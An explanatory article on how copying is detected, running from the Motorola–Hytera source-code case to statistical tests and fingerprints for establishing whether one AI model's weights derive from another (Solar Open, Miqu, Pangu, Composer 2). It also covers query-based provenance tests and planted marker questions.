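Judge Martha Pacold decided in August 2025 that the H-Series was substantially the same product and ordered Hytera to pay about $70 million in royalties and interest. She relied less on copied mistakes than on how Hytera did the redesign. A planning spreadsheet listed no rewriting for at least eight of the disputed features. Hytera reasonably objected that the spreadsheet dated from the first week of an 18-month project, but the finished software also kept much of the old structure. Hytera's own expert conceded that a testing document still contained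 information the teams were supposed to have removed.

An outsider who searched the new radios' software for Motorola's misspellings might well have found none, because renaming and rewriting code removes the details that are the best evidence of copying. The overall design is harder to change, but it is weaker evidence because it is the part that engineers working independently are most likely to have in common.

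### Innocent reasons for identical code

Two companies can get identical code, mistakes included, from the same supplier, textbook or open-source library. They might also get the same odd routine from the same AI coding assistant.

Public standards can require a mistake. When a web browser sends a site the address of the page a visitor came from, it labels the address "Referer", a misspelling of "referrer". The misspelling got into an early web standard, and software has had to reproduce it ever since.

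To check for innocent causes of a shared mistake, investigators can search public code for it, ask suppliers for their versions, and compare dates. If the mistake is in a library that both companies used lawfully, it is no longer evidence of theft. If it appears only in the victim's private code, and the victim has records of an employee making it before the rival's product existed, very few innocent explanations are left.

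Subtracting everything public can go too far, though, because the law can protect a combination of components even if each one is public. Motorola argued mainly that its secret was the particular way it had combined its components. Hytera replaced some disputed parts of the H-Series with open-source code. Each replacement was unobjectionable on its own, but the parts were still arranged in much the same way.

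### Access to the suspect product

All three companies could examine the suspect product. Huawei's routers were on sale, and a neutral expert could read the source code as part of the settlement process. AMSC's technicians had a reason to enter a Sinovel turbine, and the American owners of four others were willing to help. Motorola could buy a Hytera radio in a shop.

Some Motorola employees suspected Hytera as early as 2010 and 2011, but a company investigation in 2012 "turned up empty handed", according to Urgent Communications' *Hytera-Motorola Solutions trade-secret trial set to begin Nov. 1*. Hytera had prepared for such an inspection. In August 2008, Sam Chia, one of the former Motorola engineers, had recommended an option partly because it had "a low chance of detection" if Motorola took the code apart. Motorola did not sue until 2017, and only the lawsuit gave it the right to demand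 Hytera's source code and emails.

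## Solar Open, Miqu and Pangu: comparing the weights of two AI models

Motorola had to sue before it could read Hytera's code. But many AI developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough disk space can download two models and compare them number by number. A good comparison can show almost beyond doubt that two models share an origin. When a comparison leads to a false accusation, it is usually because nobody checked how similar unrelated models are.

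### Three days in January

South Korea's government is sponsoring a competition to build national AI models, and its rules require each team to train from scratch, starting from random weights. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage, one of the five teams, of breaking that rule. He claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model whose weights the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published. His evidence was that the LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers in each model, looked almost the same in both.

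The dispute lasted three days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. On 2 January Upstage held a public session in Seoul and disclosed its training records. On 3 January Ko apologised, saying he had gone public before cross-checking his analysis because the model mattered to the whole country. His company also published a second analysis explaining what was wrong with the first.

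### Why LayerNorm weights look alike

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A step called LayerNorm rescales each list to a standard size, which keeps training stable. It then multiplies the number at each position in the list by that position's own scale factor. These scale factors, learned during training, are the LayerNorm weights. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air both use lists of 4,096 numbers, so each LayerNorm step has 4,096 weights.

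Ko compared the weights by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between the two:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

You get a · b by multiplying each entry of a by the entry in the same position in b and adding up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

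LayerNorm weights start at 1.0 and mostly stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much will always point in roughly the same direction, even if they are unrelated. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's mean before comparing their directions, so it compares only how the values vary around the mean. In the three short made-up lists below, B is unrelated to A, and C is A after a little more training.

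| List | Values | Cosine with A | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 1.00, 1.20, 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.00, 1.20, 1.00, 0.80 | 0.98 | 0 |
| C | 0.82, 1.00, 1.20, 0.98 | 0.9999 | 0.996 |

For A and B, a · b is 0.80 + 1.20 + 1.20 + 0.80 = 4.00. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 4.08, so the cosine is 4.00/4.08, or 0.98. Both lists have a mean of 1.00. Subtracting it turns A into (−0.20, 0, 0.20, 0) and B into (0, 0.20, 0, −0.20). In each position, one of the two values is now 0, so their products are all 0 and the correlation is exactly 0.

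The cosine of two uncorrelated lists depends only on how much each one varies around its mean. If s and t are the two standard deviations, each as a fraction of its list's mean, the cosine is

1 / √((1 + s²)(1 + t²))

With 23% variation in both lists, this comes to 0.95. Two lists can therefore have a cosine close to 1 simply because both are fairly flat, even if they are not nearly identical.

### What Sionic found when it checked again

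Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeats the comparison with both measures and adds two models whose history is known. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air (training it further). Phi-3.5-MoE is a separate Microsoft model that happens to use lists of the same length.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Correlation after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
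| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By Ko's original reasoning, Solar Open would be more closely related to Microsoft's Phi than to GLM. The correlation of 0.01 is about what unrelated models would give, since two random lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance.

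Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, layer 10 of Solar Open should resemble GLM's layer 10 much more than GLM's layer 30. Layers with the same number were only slightly more similar than other pairs. Their average cosine was 0.950, compared with 0.940 for all other pairs, and the correlations were 0.013 and 0.011.

INTELLECT-3's developer did not freeze the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. In the earliest layers, fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the values, but only by tiny amounts. If the weights had been frozen, a perfect match would be little evidence of how such weights survive training.

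Fine-tuning is much lighter than the training Upstage describes, though, so INTELLECT-3 can't show what a heavily retrained copy of GLM would look like. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could also alter its LayerNorm weights and compensate elsewhere in the model. The second analysis removed Ko's evidence but didn't prove that Solar Open was independent, so Sionic AI concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't determine whether it was.

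Most press reports gave the similarity as 96.8%, but according to the second analysis, the first had found 0.99. Both are raw cosines, and they probably describe different selections of layers. Asia Business Daily gives 96.8% as the figure for "certain sections" of the model, and Sionic AI puts the individual layers between 0.94 and 0.99. But the 96.8% figure does not appear in the second analysis, and that analysis's own numbers aren't quite consistent. It gives the layers an average of 0.9497 and a standard deviation of 0.0012, which is too small for any layer to reach 0.99. Whichever figure is right, the unrelated Phi model scored at least as high.

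### What the training records added

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made the same criticism of cosine similarity at the public session. He also pointed out that LayerNorm accounts for only about 0.0004% of Solar Open, as Digital Today reports. That figure is right, since Solar Open has 48 layers with two LayerNorm steps each, which makes about 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion. Kim then said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. This doesn't follow, because comparing LayerNorm weights doesn't show whether the rest are different.

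The training records were better evidence. KoreaTechDesk reports that Kim showed logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and a graph of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. The loss started high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, rose steadily. With random weights, Solar Open could only guess among its 196,608 possible tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.2, the natural logarithm of that number. A model that started from GLM's finished weights would normally begin with a much lower loss.

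Training logs are easy to fake, and even a genuine loss graph can mislead. A developer who takes another model's weights but gives it a new vocabulary has to train part of the model from scratch, so the loss may start high and then drop suddenly. Saved checkpoints are stronger evidence, because an examiner can compare them directly with GLM. If Upstage had started from GLM, its earliest checkpoint should be the most similar, because further training would have reduced the resemblance.

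Kim also cited the models' vocabularies as evidence. According to Digital Today, Solar Open shares about 80,000 tokens with GLM, or 41% of its own vocabulary, while related models usually share more than 70%. This evidence is weaker because a developer can replace a copied model's vocabulary.

The two models do have similar designs, for an innocent reason. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared the designs of several published models and stayed close to two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. Solar Open has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, along with an additional one that is always active. With 480 processors and three months for the main training run, Upstage had good reason to pick a design that already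 worked. It could have produced this functional resemblance from published descriptions without using GLM's weights.

On 15 January the government let Upstage through to the next round and eliminated Naver Cloud, another of the five teams. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver's model used a vision encoder, the part that processes images, with weights from a Chinese model. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that this accusation also began with a cosine, of 99.51%, and that Naver admitted the encoder was Alibaba's. Unlike LayerNorm weights, most of a model's weights are scattered around zero, so unrelated lists of them have cosines near 0. A cosine of 99% can therefore be nearly conclusive for those weights, even though it can be nearly worthless for LayerNorm weights.

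### Using reordered copies as a baseline

Sionic needed Phi as a baseline for what an unrelated model looks like. Zhu and colleagues' test, which produces the p-values mentioned earlier, makes its baseline from the suspected models themselves.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculating elements. If unit 5 and unit 9 swap places, and each keeps all the weights leading into and out of it, the model still gives exactly the same answers, because the order of the units doesn't affect the calculation. Training starts from random weights and normally treats all units alike, so it was just as likely to produce any other order.

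The order of the units is therefore completely arbitrary. If someone copies a model and continues training it, unit 5 in the copy usually still resembles unit 5 in the original. If the two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 in one has no special connection with unit 5 in the other, so shuffling the units should make no systematic difference to their similarity.

The basic test has four steps:

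1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the first model's units at random, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged.
3. Measure the similarity again, and repeat this for many shuffled copies.
4. Count how many copies were at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled original was.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar) / (number of copies + 1)

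If none of the 99 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, the p-value is 1/100. If half of them are at least as similar, the p-value is about 0.5, and the test shows no sign of a relationship.

The same idea would have immediately shown the problem with the LayerNorm comparison. In the made-up example, the cosine between lists A and B is at least 0.96 however list A is reordered. A score that stays that high under any shuffling can't be evidence that one list came from the other.

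A p-value below 0.01 requires more than 99 copies, and comparing billions of weights thousands of times is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster test. For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then checks whether the pairs keep the original order. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so even ten would be very unlikely to all line up by chance, and a layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units. The test calculates a p-value for each layer from how closely the orders agree, then combines the layers by adding up −2 × ln(p), a standard method that gives an exact overall p-value when the layers' results are independent.

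The assumptions concern only the first model, so an owner who knows how that model was trained can trust the false-positive rate without relying on the suspect's word. But the suspect can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units of a copied model, because a shuffled copy looks like an unrelated model.

### The version for altered models

Zhu and colleagues developed a test that makes fewer assumptions, to deal with shuffled copies and different designs. In many language models, each hidden unit combines two signals that come from separate sets of weights. Someone who shuffles the units to disguise a copy must shuffle both sets in the same way, or the model stops working.

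The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once by the first signal and once by the second. If one model derives from the other, the two sets of pairs should be nearly the same, however much someone has shuffled the units. If the models are unrelated, the first set doesn't help predict the second. For models whose units don't work this way, the researchers train a small replacement layer to imitate the original and then test the replacement.

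This version of the test has no mathematical guarantee of its false-positive rate. Zhu and colleagues checked it on 141 pairs of independent models, and the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be for unrelated models. They also tried to fool it by taking Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and retraining each of its 32 blocks of hidden units in turn, from scratch and at twice the width. The test still detected Vicuna's relationship to Llama 2 every time, even from the retrained block alone.

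The test can also show where each part of a model came from. Meta had said it made its small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had kept.

### Results, including Miqu

Zhu and colleagues first ran the stricter tests on 21 published models with the same design as Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. The table gives some results of the fast test, applied to the weights of the hidden units. The first four rows compare models with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and the last two compare models with the 70-billion-weight version.

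| Compared with Llama 2 | Derived from it? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 3.1-70B | No | 0.57 |
| Miqu-70B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The tiny p-values are upper limits, because the true values are too small for the computer's usual number format. The most impressive of these results is for Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The order of Llemma's hidden units still showed that it was derived from Llama 2.

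The researchers also tested whether the same training alone could make two models look related. They trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. None of the tests flagged the pair. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16. This matters for accusations of theft because competing laboratories often use similar data and methods.

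Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. Code Llama derives from Llama 2, yet its predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two independent models were. Tests that use only a model's answers need a cleverer design than this comparison.

Miqu-70B was a leaked model from the French company Mistral. The test leaves no reasonable doubt that it is related to Llama 2. As evidence that this is the correct answer, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The test result alone doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Here the dates settle the matter, since Miqu appeared months after Meta had published Llama 2.

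Meta had released Llama 2 for others to build on, so Mistral could use it without stealing anything. The person who leaked Miqu had no permission from Mistral, but as with AMSC's code in Sinovel's turbines, a comparison can't show whether a copy was authorised or stolen.

### HuRef, REEF and GhostSpec

Other researchers have designed fingerprints, which are measurements of a model that should survive later changes to it. HuRef (2024) relies on the overall direction of a model's weights changing little after its main training. It also compares products of certain weight matrices that simple shuffling doesn't affect, although Zhu and colleagues found other changes that defeat it. REEF (also 2024) feeds the same texts to both models and compares the patterns of activity inside them.

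Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a third method, GhostSpec, in *Ghost in the Transformer*. GhostSpec uses the attention weights, which determine how much each word in a text influences the others. It multiplies pairs of attention matrices so that shuffling and rescaling cancel out, then computes the singular values of each product, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Further training mostly alters the small singular values, so GhostSpec compares the large ones.

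The table gives scores that Wang and colleagues measured against Llama 2-7B. They tested only HuRef's simpler measure, the direction of the weights. The three scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | HuRef direction | REEF | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, after light fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma, after 750 billion more tokens | 0.505 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
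| Copy with 70% of weights removed, then retrained | 0.783 | 0.995 | 0.965 |
| Copy cut down to 1.3 billion weights | 0.000 | 0.932 | 0.889 |
| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.503 |

Further training affects REEF and GhostSpec much less than HuRef's simple measure. Even on that measure, a middling similarity can be excellent evidence if unrelated models always score far lower. Llemma scored 0.505, compared with 0.000 for an unrelated model, and the reordering test easily identified Llemma as related.

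An unrelated model can also score almost as high as a derived one. With Mistral-7B as the original, REEF gave one derived model 0.85 and the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B 0.83. A threshold drawn between those two scores after seeing them would be hard to trust on the next model. GhostSpec classified the study's 55 pairs best overall, but the researchers chose every method's threshold to suit those same pairs, so all the methods probably look somewhat better than they would on new ones. None of these scores is a p-value or comes with a guaranteed false-positive rate.

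### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge than the one over Solar Open because the evidence is better but still incomplete. Huawei released the model's weights on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model whose weights Alibaba had published.

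Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, a recognised technique in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model to create the experts and then continues training. Qwen's developers had used upcycling to turn an earlier model into a mixture of experts.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) describe HonestAGI's method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Every layer of a model has four attention matrices. They calculate the standard deviation of each matrix's weights and plot it from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves per model. They then put the curves on a common scale and calculate the correlation between the two models' curves for each type of matrix. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3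 and 0.7.

The Pangu comparison avoids the mistake in the Solar Open analysis, because a correlation removes the average, but it has a related weakness. Each of its curves has only one point per layer, perhaps a few dozen in all, whereas each of Sionic's correlations used thousands of LayerNorm weights. If the standard deviation tends to rise or fall steadily with depth in many models, two unrelated curves can correlate strongly just because they share that trend. This could be a real problem, since correlations among the Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 even though developers generally train models of different sizes from separate random starts.

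Yoon and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate. Their widest comparison covers 12 models, which make 66 pairs. Even if every pair had consisted of independent models and none had scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true rate of such scores among independent models could still be about 4%. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of derived models would score that high. The likelihood ratio would then be about 20, which would raise a 10% suspicion to roughly 70%. A match on the reordering test is far stronger evidence.

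The group's claim that its fingerprint survives long training is partly circular. Its known examples of derived models support the method for fine-tuning and upcycling. But the group also cites Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training, about 17 times the additional training that Llemma had, as proof that even that much training can't erase the fingerprint. This assumes that Pangu derives from Qwen.

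GhostSpec gave a similar answer by a different calculation. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.93 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.95 between Pangu and another model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B. Both scores are higher than the 0.87 between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a programming model from the same family. However, the same chart gives 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and have no known connection. The researchers write that "further evidence is needed". Both methods also examine the attention weights of the same two models, so their results shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

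Zhang (2025) reports that Huawei's published files still contained a copyright notice from "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Like the misspellings in Hytera's radios, the notice is very unlikely to have appeared by accident, so it is strong evidence that some of the code came from Alibaba. It is weak evidence about the weights, because developers often reuse the public code that runs a model without using the model itself.

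Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company also said that it had used open-source code under the proper licences and labelled it, which would explain the notice. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but its removal is weak evidence either way, since the weights were public and anyone could repeat the calculation.

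The fingerprints and the denial leave the question open, but they make a connection between Pangu and Qwen much more plausible than the LayerNorm figures made one between Solar Open and GLM. The test for altered models would be a better guide than either fingerprint, particularly if it covered the attention weights, which upcycling normally leaves in place. Huawei could also settle much of the doubt by letting outsiders examine Pangu's earliest checkpoints. If the checkpoints look random and don't resemble Qwen, the accusation is very probably wrong.

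### What a match leaves open

All of these methods require both sets of weights. If a company suspects a rival that has published its weights, it can compare the two models without revealing its own weights. Outsiders then have to take the company's word for the result or find an examiner whom both sides trust, as Cisco and Huawei did for their source code. If the rival also keeps its weights secret, the company may need a court order to get them, and until then it can only query the suspect model.

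A match can also come from lawful reuse. Nvidia has openly built many of its Nemotron models on Alibaba's Qwen. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 Nemotron models, 27 of which have Qwen ancestry that Nvidia documents. For each one, it picked out the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159, using a fingerprint based on how the models process text. The fingerprint detected the real ancestry. Qwen models made up 28% of the models most similar to those 27, compared with 15% of the catalogue and 4% of the models most similar to the Nemotron models built on Llama.

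The Nemotron models that Nvidia built on its own weights had a Qwen share of 20%, also above the catalogue average. Chang and colleagues warn that shared designs, training data or teacher models can also produce similarity, and Nvidia is known to have used Qwen models to generate training data. This fingerprint measures behaviour, so these influences can affect it even when no weights were copied. They are much less likely to affect the reordering test, because training on another model's answers gives no reason for the units to end up in the same order as that model's.

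Even a match on that test could have an innocent explanation. The test assumes that the two models started from independent random weights, but computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Two teams that used the same public code, design and default seed could begin with identical weights without either having seen the other's model. This is very unlikely for large models from separate companies, and investigators can check it by running the code.

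When a match holds up, the licence and the dates usually matter more than measuring the similarity more precisely. If the original's weights were public when the second developer began training, the dispute is about credit, licence terms or, as with Naver, the rules of a competition. If they were secret, the second developer has to explain how it got them, and investigators need the same kinds of records that exposed the insiders at AMSC and Motorola.

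## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: identifying a model that can only be queried

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool now called Grok Build, released a model named Composer 2. Customers could query the model but couldn't download its weights, so nobody outside the company could run the kind of weight comparison that linked Miqu to Llama 2. Within hours, a developer still worked out that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

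The developer had found a name that Cursor apparently forgot to hide. Investigators can't count on such mistakes, so researchers have designed query tests, which try to establish a model's ancestry from its answers alone. Some of these tests can give very strong evidence, but the studies behind them used models far smaller than Composer 2. The tests that best guard against false positives also require something only the original developer has, such as a record of how it trained its model.

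### The name in the traffic

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how the developer, who posts on X as Fynn, passed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that shows each outgoing message. In one message, Cursor requested a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn published the name and suggested that Cursor should at least have changed it. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

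The name was good evidence because the resemblance was arbitrary. Nothing about writing code requires a model to have "kimi" in its file name. But a label is separate from the weights, so an engineer could have kept an old name after replacing the model. Cursor could also have sent only some requests to Kimi. Lee Robinson, Cursor's head of developer education, removed that doubt the same day by confirming the connection. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi in the announcement.

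Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so Cursor had no need to steal them. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). VentureBeat raises the smaller question of whether Cursor had at first given Moonshot the credit that the licence requires. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said that the new model started from the same Kimi weights.

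Composer 2 is a difficult case for query tests because Cursor changed Kimi a great deal. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Computing power is only a rough measure of how much a model changes, since reinforcement learning uses much of it to generate the attempts. But most derived models in published tests were retrained much less.

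### Excess agreement

The simplest query test compares the next words that models choose. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes a version with four steps:

1. Collect random short prompts, leaving out any with an obvious next word. Almost every model would continue "To be or not to" in the same way.
2. Give the prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and several unrelated control models, and record the first token each one produces.
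3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. Check whether the agreement with the parent is higher than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

For the last step, the researchers use a standard test for comparing two percentages. If the suspect agrees with the parent on a share a of the n prompts and with a control on a share b, and m is the average of a and b, then the usual formula is

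z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m)/n)

Suppose a suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 64% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. Then z is about 4.1, and a difference that large would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. The test becomes stricter with more controls, because each comparison adds a chance of error.

The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of all the real links (its recall). When the researchers chose the prompts on which the known models disagreed most, they got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts.

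On the set of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision can fall because z grows with the number of prompts even when the difference in agreement stays the same. If a suspect agrees with an unrelated model on 58% of prompts and with the closest control on 55%, z is about 1.4 with 1,000 prompts, which is too low to be evidence of a link. With 10,000 prompts it is about 4.3. The difference is then real, but it may exist only because two developers used similar training text.

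The choice of controls matters at least as much. With just four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other. Someone testing a coding model needs other coding models as controls, or ordinary similarities between such models will look suspicious. The controls also should not share the suspect's ancestry. Composer 2.5, for example, would be a bad control for Composer 2, because strong agreement between the two could hide the link to Kimi.

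*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear false positive. The researchers compared two small models from Pythia, a family of research models with published training records. The two had been trained separately on nearly the same text. One agreed with the other on 80% of prompts, but with a fine-tuned copy of itself on only 77%. The unrelated controls scored between 49% and 65%. The test therefore linked the two independent models, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and they drew their prompts from text that both models had probably trained on, which may have made the agreement unusually high. But competing AI companies also train on much of the same text.

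The precision figures also depend on what share of the tested models were derived. If 500 of 1,000 suspect models were derived, a test with 80% recall and 90% precision would correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag about 44 of the other 500, a false-positive rate of roughly 9%. If only 10 of the 1,000 were derived, the same test would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 88, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false.

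Precision was close to 100% when the researchers named one possible parent in advance, because an error then produced a false positive only if it pointed to that model. This is less reassuring if the accuser chose the suspect because the two models already seemed alike.

### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues rely on the order in which a developer fed text to its model. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so training another model on similar data wouldn't reproduce that order. A model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages it saw late in training, because later training partly overwrites the effects of earlier passages. The paper's title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which scraped-off writing remains faintly visible beneath newer text.

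To run the test, the tester takes a large random sample of passages from the supposed parent's training text and notes when each one appeared in training. The tester then gets the probability that the suspect gives to each passage and compares it with the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easier than others for any model to predict. The last step is to calculate the rank correlation between these adjusted probabilities and the passages' order in training. If the suspect derives from the parent, later passages should tend to have higher adjusted probabilities.

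An independent model should show no such pattern, even if its developer used the same text. The parent's order came from a random shuffle in another company's training run, which had no effect on the independent model. Any correlation is then due to chance, and because the probability of a chance correlation of a given size is known, the tester can set the false-positive rate exactly, however similar the training data. The two Pythia models that the agreement test wrongly linked had p-values of 0.15 and 0.96 when the researchers tested each against the other's training order.

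This guarantee holds only if the developer shuffled its training text randomly. If it saved its best-written text for last, an independent model might also predict that text more easily. Many developers train in several phases with different kinds of text. The tester can then use the order within one shuffled phase.

The pattern is faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The result's strength in standard deviations is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives 1, which chance could easily produce. Over a million passages it gives 10, a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

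Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another open research family. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. Six models unrelated to the Pythia training runs all had p-values above 0.1. According to the paper's appendix, the tests used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and 1 million to 5 million for OLMo. The main text gives similar numbers but in tokens rather than passages, so the amount of text used is uncertain.

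The method also showed that one popular Pythia model was almost certainly mislabelled. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the text without duplicates, but it showed no trace of that version's order and a very clear trace of the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Longer training weakened the trace without removing it. The test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for one OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training, and below 10⁻⁴ for a second after another 2.3 trillion, though the second result required 256 million tokens of queries. Both models had continued training on the same general text, so these results don't show how a switch to mostly code and reinforcement learning would affect the trace.

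Many commercial services return text but not probabilities. The tester can still give the suspect model the start of each passage and note whether it produces the right next token. This test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model, with one attempt at each of 3 million passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test with 8 million very short passages would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model.

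The training record is the harder requirement to meet. For Composer 2, only Moonshot or someone it trusted with the record could have run the test. If weights were stolen, the victim would have the record. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its training text, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could repeat the test.

They also looked for the trace in text that a model had already written, without querying the model. One method counts short phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. Even for an unmodified model, it needed more than a million tokens to produce a p-value of 0.025. Another method retrains copies of the parent on the last part of its training data in a different order, then checks whether the original gives the text a higher probability than the copies do. In very small models, this worked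 with only 320 tokens, but it lost its power once the suspect was fine-tuned on about 1% as much text as the original training used.

If a model's writing carries a trace of its training order, a model distilled from it might pick up some of that trace by training on enough of the writing. The guarantee against false positives covers only suspects unaffected by the parent's training run, and that run affects a distilled model through the parent's answers. The trace would probably be much fainter than in a derived model, but the study didn't measure it.

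### Planted markers

Before releasing a model, a developer can also train it to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions, much as mapmakers put invented villages on their maps. If a rival's model later gives the same answers to those questions, it probably derives from the developer's model.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), each question is 16 tokens long and each answer is a single token. To choose an answer, the researchers list the model's most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 80%, then pick at random from the three next most likely tokens. The answer is plausible enough that learning it should do little harm to the model, but it isn't one the model would normally give.

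The random choice also limits false positives. An independent model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching the secret answer, since there are three possible answers. If a tester asks 10 questions, an independent model has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of getting them all right. A derived model can be identified without a perfect score. If it still gives 60 of 100 secret answers, the probability of an independent model doing as well is less than one in a million.

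The researchers planted 24,576 markers in Llama 3.1-8B. A large supply is useful because a marker stops being secret once its owner shows it to a court or outside examiner. To test whether markers survive further training, they fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. With 8,192 markers, more than 60% (at least 4,900) survived. They did not measure survival with all 24,576, and the share could be lower because more markers have to fit into the same weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca is also tiny compared with the training that Cursor gave Kimi.

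Markers need very few queries and no probabilities. Their main disadvantage is that the developer has to plant them before the theft. A marker can also fail in the way Agloe did. If the secret questions and answers appear on the internet, an independent developer may collect them with the rest of its training data.

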